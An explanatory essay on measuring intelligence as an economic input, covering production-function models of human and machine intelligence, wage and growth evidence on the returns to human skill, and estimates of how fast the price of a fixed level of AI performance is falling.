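# Measuring and predicting the economic impact of human and machine intelligence

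## What does it mean to treat intelligence as an input to production?

Economists explain an economy's output by its inputs, or factors of production. Traditionally these are land, labour and capital, where capital means machines, buildings and other lasting things that people have made. Intelligence, the ability to achieve goals across many tasks, has seldom been counted as a separate input. For most of history it hardly needed to be, because employers got intelligence by hiring people. That is less true now that computer programs can translate, write software and answer customers. Since 2024, several economists and the head of one large AI company have proposed counting intelligence separately, as a service that both people and machines supply.

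A goal-based definition is close to one already in official use. Statistics Canada defines AI as systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* lists this definition beside a similar one from Eurostat. A brain or a trained AI model is a stock, which exists whether or not anyone uses it. Production uses the flow of services from that stock, such as an hour of a lawyer's attention or one pass of a model over a contract.

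### The economic vocabulary

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input. For a bakery, it might give the number of loaves made by a given number of bakers and ovens. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit while the other inputs stay fixed. A second baker at a single oven may add a hundred loaves a day, and a sixth may add none because the oven is already full. An elasticity expresses the same sort of relation in percentages. If one per cent more ovens yields 0.4 per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to ovens is 0.4.

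Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as margarine can replace butter, and complements if they are needed together, like a left shoe and a right shoe. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a producer replaces one input with another when their relative prices change. Suppose mixing machines become one per cent cheaper relative to bakers' wages. If the bakery responds by raising its ratio of machines to bakers by more than one per cent, the elasticity is above one and the two are substitutes. If the ratio rises by less, they are complements. An input's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. When an input gets cheaper, its cost share rises if it is a substitute for the others and falls if it is a complement.

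Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. If a bakery sells more bread with the same staff and ovens because the manager has rearranged the morning's work, its TFP has gone up.

One formula holds most of this together:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is a number between zero and one, and A stands for everything else that affects output. The elasticity of output is a with respect to capital and 1−a with respect to labour. These sum to one, so doubling both inputs doubles output. The marginal product of labour is (1−a)·Y/L, which shrinks as more workers share the same capital. For small changes, the growth rate of Y equals the growth rate of A, plus a times that of K, plus 1−a times that of L.

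Statisticians can't observe A directly, so they measure the other quantities, take the value of a from capital's share of costs, and find the growth of A by subtraction. According to the handbook chapter by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, using cost shares this way assumes that markets are competitive, so that each input earns the value of its marginal product, and that returns to scale are constant.

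For example, output of private non-farm businesses in the United States grew 2.6 per cent in 2025, while capital input grew 2.7 per cent and labour input 1.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). The two inputs combined grew 1.7 per cent, which implies that a is roughly 0.4. Capital therefore accounts for about one percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.7. TFP, the residual, grew 0.8 per cent. Because of rounding, the three contributions add up to slightly less than 2.6.

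### Where intelligence sits in the standard accounts

Standard measures of labour input, the L in a production function, already include some of the contribution of intelligence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity Release Technical Notes* describe how the agency groups hours of work by age, education and sex and weights each group by its share of the wage bill, so that an hour from a well-paid group counts for more. This adjustment, called labour composition, rose 0.6 per cent in 2025 while hours rose 0.4 per cent, so more than half of the growth in labour input that year came from a change in who was working. But the adjustment captures intelligence only so far as age, education and sex predict wages. Two people of the same age, education and sex count the same however well they think, and a tool that helps both of them think better does not change the index.

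K already mixes the intelligence of people with the intelligence of machines. The agency's capital measure covers 90 types of asset, including computers, software, and research and development (R&D). Capital input grew 2.7% in 2024, and intellectual property products (software, R&D and artistic originals) contributed 1.6 percentage points of that growth. Much of this intellectual property is human thought that firms have paid for and kept, such as the knowledge gained from years of research.

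AI is also part of K, at least in principle. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts recommended classing it as computer software, ideally with an "of which" line so that countries can show it separately. The drafters observed that the existing category suited products of intellect "rather than something that is intellectual", and proposed widening the wording to include systems that perform tasks autonomously. Even with the extra line, the accounts would show AI as an asset only for whoever owns it. A law firm that pays for a model month by month, with no long-term contract, is buying a service, which the accounts subtract when calculating the firm's value added. AI chips are classed as equipment. The OECD noted in 2026 that AI investment still had no standard definition as an asset category and fell across at least three existing ones: computing and communications equipment,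 software and databases, and R&D.

Whatever K and L don't capture ends up in A, along with better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources from worse firms to better ones. The cost-share weights also tend to put some of AI's contribution in A, because they credit an input with what buyers pay for it. If a developer sells a service for far less than it is worth to the customer, most of the difference will tend to appear as unexplained productivity. This may well be happening. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, suggest that AI companies are still deliberately keeping prices low to grow quickly.

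### The proposal

In October 2024, Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* urged people thinking about AI to talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more people can achieve when intelligence rises and everything else stays the same. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells machine intelligence, and the essay is mainly about the good such a product might do, but this idea is about its limits. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help much. Amodei wanted to know which other inputs limit what can be achieved when intelligence is plentiful.

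Amodei listed five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves, and called the list a guess. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells take time to divide, and a project that needs many experiments in sequence has a minimum length. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few accelerator results to choose among them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that vastly more computing power extends forecasts only slightly. People also impose constraints through law, habit and politics, which Amodei says have held back working technologies such as nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, physical laws limit how many transistors fit on a chip and how little energy a computation can use. The list doesn't name machinery or money as separate factors, which is odd because the planes in the earlier example are machinery.

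An obstacle that limits what intelligence can achieve this year may matter less in ten years. A smarter biologist cannot make a mouse age faster but might invent a test that does not need the mouse. Amodei therefore expected the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time, though some, like the speed of light, will always be limits. So a marginal return to intelligence means little unless the time period is specified.

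Amodei also suggested signs that a field has high returns to intelligence. In biology, a small number of researchers make the big discoveries, often repeatedly, which points to skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come years sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but nobody repurposed it for some 25 years. These signs are reasonable clues but weak measurements, because a discovery looks overdue only after somebody has made it, and nobody counts the ones that really did have to wait for an instrument. The essay contains no empirical estimate of these returns. Amodei named research on general-purpose technologies, and on the intangible investments that complement them, as the closest work economists had done.

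Economists and business researchers have since tried to add machine intelligence to the production function. In *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025) proposed "digital labor", the capacity of AI systems to do cognitive work autonomously, as a factor alongside capital and human labour. Firms create it by investing, as they do capital, but it performs work, as labour does. The return goes to its owner rather than to a worker as wages. Farach and colleagues also point out that digital labor can become obsolete quickly, since a better algorithm can suddenly make last year's model nearly worthless, and that making another copy costs almost nothing.

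A trained model is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others. But running the model requires chips, and a chip that is busy with one customer's query is not free for the next customer's. The service that enters production is therefore scarce even when the model file is not. Non-rivalry also does not distinguish digital labour from capital, since ordinary intangible capital such as software is non-rival too in Farach and colleagues' own comparison.

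Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, write output as Y = F(K, L, Λ), where K is physical capital, L is human labour, and Λ is the effective capacity of "artificial labour", which rises with both the amount and the quality of AI. The model first combines human and artificial labour in a weighted average, in which the weight on Λ is the share of tasks that machines perform, and then combines that average with physical capital. Artificial labour is used like labour in production, but it is accumulated and owned like capital. Because it does workers' tasks, adding to it can lower or raise labour income, depending on how closely it substitutes for people. It also earns income for its owners, who can save that income and buy more artificial labour. Beyond a threshold that Edhan and Hellman call breakaway, the savings from capital and artificial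 labour pay for further automation without workers' savings.

The Polish economist Jakub Growiec thinks production should be divided into physical action and information processing, not into people and machines. In the 2026 version by Growiec and colleagues, output is Y = F(K, S), where K is physical capital and S = G(H, AI) is a single cognitive input that combines human cognitive work H with AI. This is the clearest formal statement of intelligence as an input that both people and machines supply. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses an earlier version, explains why the difference between the two suppliers still matters. Human cognitive work grows with population, whereas digital software grows with the stock of computing hardware, and an economy can keep adding hardware per person indefinitely.

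### The case for leaving AI in capital

Many economists see no need to treat AI as a separate factor of production, because it behaves like capital. People build it, own it and rent it out, and it loses value over time. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) count everything reproducible as "capital", including compute, robots, power plants and factories. They add a separate factor only for things nobody can reproduce, such as the rare minerals in chips. The reason is that economists have largely separated factors by how their supply responds, and the supply of all kinds of machines responds to investment.

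Economists also have a way to represent the labour-like side of AI, called task models. These treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Automation moves a task from people to machines, and the automation share is the fraction of tasks that machines do. A tax office that lets software check routine returns while staff handle disputed ones has automated a task without adding a new factor of production. At least one newer framework includes the task model as a special case. *Augmented Human Capital* (2026) describes a "digital labor stock" with an amplification term, and its framework reduces to the standard task model when that term is switched off.

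Task models arose partly because the simple production function was too coarse. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that a single capital term, K, covers too many kinds of capital to be informative about AI, and that a single labor term, L, cannot explain why typists declined while other clerical workers did not. But economists who treat AI as capital can meet the first objection by splitting K, and some do. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, model AI as a distinct capital input. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives AI capital its own stock and depreciation rate.

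Describing machine intelligence as "a distinct kind of capital that does workers' tasks" differs little, except in name, from describing it as "artificial labour that people own and accumulate". The substantive disagreement is over whether to combine human and machine thinking into one quantity. Combining them makes it possible to measure three things that a task model with a single capital term, K, leaves out or blurs.

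Treating intelligence as an input to production helps explain why AI does or doesn't raise output. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models an economy with one sector for physical production and another for intelligence. In this model, the marginal product of AI is the extra output from a unit of intelligence multiplied by the extra intelligence from a unit of AI. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system and treats no more patients. The system may think poorly, or it may think well but the hospital is short of beds. The hospital would need a better system in the first case and more beds in the second, but an estimate of the return on AI capital would be the same in both, near zero.

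The share of tasks that are automated also misses improvement in tasks that machines already do. It rises when software takes over checking tax returns, but doesn't change when next year's software checks them twice as well. Task models can represent this improvement because they have a productivity term for each task. But a general gain in intelligence raises many of those terms together, and a separate variable for intelligence would capture it as a single change.

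The fraction of an economy's intelligence that comes from machines is meaningful only if human and machine intelligence can be measured in the same unit. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows that a task model can supply one. He measures each human skill by the compute a machine would need to replicate it, so a worker is equivalent to some number of calculations per second. This conversion assumes that machines can do all the work people do with a finite amount of compute. For skills that no machine can yet replicate, the compute equivalent is infinite, so human and machine intelligence can't be meaningfully added together.

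The weak point of treating intelligence as an input is that it lacks a convenient unit. Farach and colleagues are encouraged by the history of human capital, which economists resisted in the middle of the twentieth century but had built into the standard growth model by 1992. However, economists could measure schooling in years and enrolments, and intelligence has no measure as convenient. Models also differ in how they classify data centres. Growiec and colleagues count chips as physical capital and include only AI software in the cognitive input, while Kording and Marinescu count both hardware and algorithms as AI capital, which is part of their intelligence input. A claim that "most income will go to physical capital" can therefore mean nearly the same as "most income will go to compute". Anyone who adds intelligence to the accounts must also subtract it from labour (L), capital (K) and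 productivity (A) to avoid counting it twice.

### Increase, total and value

Suppose intelligence can be measured in a usable unit, and let H be the amount that people supply in a year and M the amount that machines supply. People often ask when machines will supply "most" intelligence, which can be read as three questions with different answers.

The machine share of the total is M/(H+M). The machine share of the increase is the increase in M over the year divided by the increase in H+M. The machine share of the value is the income from M divided by the income from both, so it depends on prices as well as amounts.

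Machines' share of the growth in intelligence, their share of the total supply and their share of the income it earns can differ widely. Suppose people supply 1,000 units of intelligence and machines supply 10. If the human supply grows one per cent a year and the machine supply doubles every year, each adds 10 units in the first year. Machines then provide half of that year's increase, though they began the year with only about one per cent of the total. If both growth rates hold, machines supply more than half of the total after about seven years. If a unit of machine intelligence then earns a tenth of what a human unit earns, machine intelligence accounts for about 11 per cent of the income.

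In general, machines supply most of the increase once M/H exceeds the human growth rate divided by the machine growth rate. When people's supply barely grows, a tiny M is enough. Hours worked in American business fell by 0.1 per cent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If workers' skills had not improved, machines would have supplied more than all of any net increase that year, however little work they did. Machines' share of the increase is therefore an early signal, but it shows almost nothing about whether people or machines do most of the work.

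An input's share of income need not rise with its quantity. In the scenario where AI remains a tool that complements human thinking, Growiec and colleagues find that AI's share of income tends to zero even though AI grows faster than human cognitive work, because human thinking stays scarce and so receives most of the income. If machines can replace people in every essential task, the human share shrinks instead, and the gains go increasingly to the slowest-growing necessary input, which in their framework is compute and robots. For that scenario, Restrepo finds that labour's share of GDP cannot exceed the human share of all compute, counting people at their compute equivalent. Even if machines come to supply nearly all the intelligence in use, almost none of the income or almost all of it could therefore go to them, depending on the elasticity of substitution between human and machine thinking.

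## How much does human intelligence add to output?

Wages are the most direct evidence of what one person's intelligence is worth. If employers compete for workers, pay roughly follows marginal product, so the pay gap between people who differ only in skill estimates what the extra skill produces. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) allows such comparisons across many countries because it tests adults in numeracy, literacy and problem solving and asks what they earn. The tests cover only part of the ability to achieve goals across many tasks, and far less than everything employers pay for.

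### What employers pay for skill

Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015), in *Returns to skills around the world*, used the survey's first results, from 23 countries. On average, a worker who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy (the step from the middle of the distribution to about the 84th percentile) earned about 18 per cent more. The premium ranged from 12 per cent in Finland to 28 per cent in the United States. *Coping with Change*, a later paper by Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, extended the comparison to 32 countries and found higher returns where the economy had recently grown faster, which fits the idea that skill raises earnings most when work is changing.

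Estimates from the 2022–23 survey are lower. The OECD's *Outcomes of investment in skills* puts the premium at 9 per cent, and Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz put it at 11 per cent. But both estimates compare people with the same years of schooling, which the 18 per cent estimate does not. People who are good with numbers tend to stay in school longer, so holding schooling fixed removes part of what their skill earns them. The drop from 18 to 11 per cent is therefore weak evidence that skill has lost value. Lassébie and colleagues found that the wage return to a standard deviation of schooling fell by 2.2 percentage points over the decade between the surveys, but they list no such fall for numeracy.

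The numeracy premium shrinks from 11 to 7 per cent when workers are compared within the same occupation, so more than a third of it comes from getting into better-paid jobs. That part may overstate the gain to the whole economy. One person who becomes more numerate may become an actuary, but if everyone becomes more numerate, insurers will not need that many more actuaries. On the other hand, Lassébie and colleagues treat wage returns as a lower bound on the productivity gain, since employers may keep some of what a skilled worker adds. They also warn that their figures are associations, not causal effects, because each person was surveyed only once.

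The premium is larger in high-skilled occupations and for workers who have more autonomy and cooperate more with colleagues. So even among people, the marginal return to intelligence depends heavily on the job.

### Does the return flatten at the top?

Intelligence could raise pay on average but add little among the ablest people. If so, intelligence beyond the usual human range might not be worth much more. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the wages of 59,000 Swedish men to their scores on a compulsory military test. Ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The researchers attribute this partly to luck and the social environment people are born into (University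 of Amsterdam, 2023).

However, this study measures average ability at each level of pay. Estimating the return to intelligence requires average pay at each level of ability, which can show a different pattern. A few lucky founders with ordinary scores would lower the average ability of top earners even if every extra point of ability raised a person's expected pay.

Results from neighbouring countries also differ. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the exercise with Finnish conscripts, including 336,000 men with complete records, and found no plateau. Average ability rose faster near the top of the pay scale, and average pay rose faster near the top of the ability scale. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found that both relationships were steepest at the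 top in both countries. The top 1 per cent of earners scored on average one standard deviation above median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom 1 per cent.

Sweden therefore looks like the exception, though Terviö could not explain why. The larger samples show no sign that earnings stop rising with intelligence within the human range, at least for Nordic men. But a steep rise in pay at the top doesn't prove that productivity rises as steeply. In some professions, someone slightly better than a rival wins the whole contract, so the gap in their pay exaggerates the gap in what they could have produced. Patents are less affected by this problem. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest visuospatial scores became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median.

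### Test scores and national growth

Wages leave out whatever a capable person adds to other people's output. An engineer's design may make a thousand strangers more productive, and the engineer's salary reflects little of that. Comparisons between countries can in principle pick up such spillovers.

Economists traditionally measured a country's human capital by its average years of schooling (Hanushek and Woessmann 2020, *Education knowledge capital and economic growth*). They then estimated how growth in GDP per person over several decades varied with schooling. Hanushek and Woessmann instead use scores on international tests, because pupils learn far more per year in some countries than in others. They also include each country's initial income, since poor countries can grow quickly by adopting what richer countries already use. According to *Knowledge capital*, Woessmann's summary of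 this work, initial income alone accounts for a quarter of the differences in long-run growth, and adding test scores raises this to three quarters.

A gain of 25 points in a country's average score on PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, is associated with roughly half a percentage point of extra growth a year in the long run, which would make income about 22 per cent higher after 40 years. Twenty-five points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would raise wages by only 3 to 5 per cent at the premiums above. The estimated gain in national income is thus about five to eight times the gain in wages.

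A similar gap appears in research on IQ. In *IQ in the Production Function*, Jones and Schneider (2010) found that, among immigrants in the United States, each extra point in the home country's average IQ predicted 1 per cent higher wages, about the same as in studies of individuals within one country. When they put this figure into a production function, differences in average IQ explained about one-sixth of global inequality in log income. Across countries, though, earlier research described by Econlib found that each IQ point goes with about 6 per cent higher wages. A ten-point difference in IQ would then mean 10 per cent higher pay on the first figure and almost 80 per cent on the second.

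Garett Jones's explanation is that in some industries a single mistake can ruin the product, so capable workers raise one another's productivity. He argues that pay in these industries also raises wages elsewhere. In earlier work, Jones calculated that moving a country from the bottom tenth of the IQ distribution to the top tenth would raise living standards by 75 to 350 per cent. This wide range suggests that the data leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

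The extra effect might also not come from intelligence. Rich countries can afford better schools, food and health care, all of which raise test scores, so growth may raise skills. Hanushek acknowledges this concern in *The economic value of improved schools* and argues that measuring skills correctly answers it. Jones also argues that reverse causation is small. Better tests remove a lot of noise, but they can't by themselves show which way the causation runs.

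Institutions are another possible cause. A country with honest courts and a competent civil service may have both good schools and fast growth. The immigrant evidence reduces this problem, because all of Jones and Schneider's subjects worked under American institutions. But it supports only the smaller figure of 1 per cent per point, and immigrants are not a random sample of their home countries.

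Breton reanalysed the growth data and found that higher test scores raised growth only in countries with little schooling. Where adults averaged more than 7.5 years of school in 1985, more investment in schooling raised growth but higher scores did not. If that is right, Hanushek and Woessmann's estimate provides little evidence about today's rich economies.

National IQ figures are also much poorer data than PISA scores. The best-known collection, by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, uses small and unrepresentative samples for some countries and estimates missing figures by averaging those of neighbouring countries. PISA tested 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies in 2025 (OECD, 2026). But long-run growth studies also need scores from decades ago, when far fewer countries took part.

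The wage evidence is a safer basis than the cross-country studies for a comparison with machines. It probably misses real spillovers, but the cross-country studies do not establish how large they are.

### Labour quality and research

Growth accounting applies the wage approach to a whole economy. The US labour composition index, which gives more weight to hours from better-paid groups, grew 0.5 per cent a year from 1987 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Labour makes up about two-thirds of total costs, so this added roughly a third of a percentage point to annual output growth. In 2025 it contributed 0.4 points of the 2.2 per cent rise in output per hour.

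A single year's figure can mislead, because the index can change with the mix of people in work even if no one's intelligence does. It rose 2.8 per cent in 2020 because employers mostly laid off less-skilled workers, and fell 0.8 per cent in 2021 when many of them returned.

The accounts also miss much of what researchers contribute. When an idea benefits firms that did not pay for it, the accounts generally count the gain in TFP, the unexplained residual. TFP grew 0.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 2025, almost three times the contribution of labour composition, but nobody knows how much of that growth came from research.

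Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined what researchers achieve by splitting growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If the number of researchers rises and growth doesn't, research productivity must have fallen. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a clear example. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one contributes less than one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Economists have found the same pattern across industries, products and firms. Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes their finding that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves every 13 years. To keep growth constant, research effort would have to double every 13 years, or grow about 5.5 per cent a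 year.

Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, can fall even when researchers add as much output as before. If a team of ten adds one unit of output to an economy of 100, and a generation later the same team adds one unit to an economy of 200, its measured productivity has halved. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why a fixed number of researchers should be expected to produce a fixed percentage of growth. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that growth can continue despite falling research productivity, because research effort can rise to offset it. Still, on Bloom and colleagues' evidence, steady growth has needed a fast-growing supply of human research effort, and the same decline in productivity could limit what machines add to research.

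### How fast the human supply grows

The human supply of intelligence grows when more people work, when they work longer and when they become more skilled. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines these in its measure of labour input, here for private non-farm businesses in the United States:

| Period | Hours worked | Labour composition | Labour input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 1.7% a year | 0.5% | 2.2% |
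| 2000–2007 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 2019–2025 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Almost all the variation comes from hours. Skill, as wages measure it, has grown at a nearly constant rate.

No equally good series exists for the world, but a rough estimate is possible. World population is growing by a little under 1 per cent a year. Lassébie and colleagues find that about three extra years of schooling go with 15 per cent higher wages, or nearly 5 per cent per year. If average schooling rises by one year per decade, it adds just under 0.5 per cent a year, close to the American figure for labour composition. Weighting people by their wages lowers the sum of the two somewhat, because most new workers live in poor countries where pay is low.

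Changes in test scores may add to this or subtract from it. Scores rose through much of the twentieth century. Swedish men born in 1975 scored 4.4 percentile points higher in logical reasoning than men born in 1962, according to CEPR, a network of economists. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation. In Finland, the gain over roughly the same birth years was about four-tenths of a standard deviation, judging by Terviö's figures for the military's nine-point scale. At 11 per cent of wages per standard deviation, such gains are worth between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent a year. They partly overlap with the gain from schooling, so adding the two would count some of it twice.

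More recently, scores have fallen in many rich countries. Between 2015 and 2025 the average PISA score across OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics, the OECD reports. Fifteen-year-olds typically gain about 20 points in a year of school, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. The fall was smaller in the non-OECD countries that took part, at 16 points in reading and 8 in mathematics. Skills have slipped among some adults as well. The share with low literacy or numeracy rose significantly in 11 of 27 countries over about a decade, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*

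This decline will reach the workforce slowly, because each year's school leavers replace only about one worker in forty. If they score a quarter of a standard deviation below the pupils of 2015, the wage premiums above imply that they reduce average labour quality by around 0.1 per cent a year or less. Hanushek and Woessmann's estimate implies a much larger loss, about half a percentage point of annual growth in the long run, while Breton's implies almost no effect on rich countries.

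The human supply plausibly grows by 0.5 to 2 per cent a year, with 1 to 1.5 per cent most likely. The low end applies if hours barely grow and falling test scores cancel most of the gains from schooling. The high end applies only if the workforce grows by 1 per cent or more and skills improve faster than they have in the United States. If the machine supply doubled every year, machines would provide most of the yearly increase in the combined supply once their total passed a threshold between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the human total.

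The range does not fit research. If Bloom and colleagues are right, research effort has had to grow by around 5 per cent a year, several times faster than the workforce, to keep economic growth steady. Researchers are too few for this to change the total much: if they supplied 2 per cent of all human intelligence, 5 per cent growth in their number would add 0.1 percentage points to the total's yearly growth. But machines would have to supply a larger share of research than of work in general before they accounted for most of the yearly increase in research effort.

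## How much machine intelligence is there, and what does it cost?

Economists measure human intelligence in hours of work, weighted by wages. Computers have no working hours or wages, so researchers measure machine intelligence by the calculations that chips perform, the tokens (word fragments) that models read and write, models' test scores, or the hours of human work that machines could replace. The choice of method greatly affects the result. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, converted OpenAI's computing power into an equivalent number of human workers and got estimates ranging from about 100,000 to 80 million.

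### Four possible units

Calculations are the easiest unit to estimate, because you can multiply the number of chips a company runs by their speed. But developers keep finding ways to get the same answer with fewer calculations. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the number of calculations needed for a given task falls to about a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, the same number of calculations would accomplish about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, which makes calculations an awkward unit for comparing machine intelligence between years.

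AI companies usually charge developers by the token, and some publish total token counts. But these totals count a token from a large, reliable model the same as one from a small, unreliable model, and much of the text they count is repeated. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, and the model processes the earlier text again at each step. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, and human users for 1.4 trillion, but that most of the agents' tokens are repeated text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark of long coding sessions in which a cache, a store of earlier results, already holds more than 95 per cent of the model's input.

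Benchmark scores measure how capable a model is, but not how much machine intelligence there is. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models of September 2024 (Epoch AI, 2026). Like temperatures, these scores can't be added together to get a total, so two models that each score 100 are not equivalent to one that scores 200.

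Human-equivalent hours are the time people would need to do what the machines did. This is the only unit that lets us add machine intelligence to human intelligence and so calculate the machine share of the total. Its drawback is that the exchange rate between tokens and human hours varies by task, so the answer depends on which tasks are compared. As Epoch AI points out, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, translates a page with far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it. On some other jobs, no number of tokens is enough for it to do the work.

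### The price of a fixed level of performance

Price is easier to measure than quantity, because the buyer can hold performance fixed. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score, such as 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level.
2. For each model that reaches the score, multiply the tokens it uses per question by the price of a token.
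3. Take the cheapest model.
4. Repeat this every quarter and see how the cost changes.

In an example from Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the cost of scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of about 725 in less than 18 months. It went from about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI o3 model in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

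*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) applied the method to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost of achieving a given score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It has fallen faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold).

The cost of a given level of performance also falls fastest when that level is new. At first it drops by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it drops by 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. The cost in the GPQA example fell roughly 80-fold a year, so the example belongs to the early phase and is a poor guide to the average. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up.

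In a comment on their article, the economist Nils Lehr objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may account for part of the fall in prices. This is a good reason to doubt that prices equal costs in any one year, but subsidies explain much less of the trend. If a company always charged half its costs, its prices would fall exactly as fast as its costs. For subsidies alone to produce a 13-fold fall every year, a company that started by charging its full costs would have to charge a thirteenth of them after one year and less than a hundredth after two.

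### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues estimated a slower fall in cost, 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, then estimated how that cost changed over time for models with equal scores. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and so exclude 2023, when the technology was newer and prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had less evidence for some tests than for others, with 138 prices for GPQA Diamond but only 21 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering.

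Both studies find that the price falls faster at higher levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by their GPQA scores, and the cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band but only 1.7-fold in the bottom one. Any single rate of decline for "the price of intelligence" is therefore an average of very different rates.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated much faster declines, of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but it measured the price per token. Reasoning models generate many tokens of working before they answer, so the price per token can fall much faster than the price per answer.

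Gundlach and colleagues also split the fall into three causes, which multiply together:

fall in price = hardware × algorithms × competition

They start with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because many companies can sell access to the same model, none can charge much more than it costs to run, so falling prices for open models should mostly reflect better technology. Dividing this price decline by the decline in hardware prices leaves a roughly 3-fold annual decline, which they attribute to better algorithms. They estimate the effect of competition by dividing the price decline for closed models by the decline for open ones.

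By this estimate, algorithms contributed more to the fall than either hardware or competition. If the total fall is 5- to 10-fold and algorithms account for a factor of three, hardware and competition together account for a factor of about 1.7 to 3.3. However, the figure for algorithms is a residual, much like TFP, so it also includes better training data, the training of small models on the output of large ones, and any change in the profit margins on open models.

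### The price of everything on sale

The lowest price among models with a given score is the right measure for buyers who always switch to the cheapest one, but many buyers don't. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models to build a measure closer to an official price index.

Statisticians have two standard ways to measure price changes when products are improving. A matched-model index follows the price of each product from month to month. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality and uses that estimate to calculate how the price of constant quality has changed. The two differ greatly for AI, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at about the same price. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7 per cent a year and the hedonic index by about 40 per cent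 a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent for the hedonic estimate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index, so it would miss most of such a fall.

Even a fall of 40 per cent a year is much smaller than a 13-fold fall, which is 92 per cent. Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counts. Zhu includes models that are poor value for money, and measures the price of tokens without adjusting for how many a task takes. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar but milder effect. The yearly fall they measured was smaller by almost a factor of two when they included models that an earlier rival had beaten on both price and score. The period also matters. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when new models arrived, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

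Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This isn't strong evidence against Emberson and Roodman, because Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, and the series covers only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest in their data.

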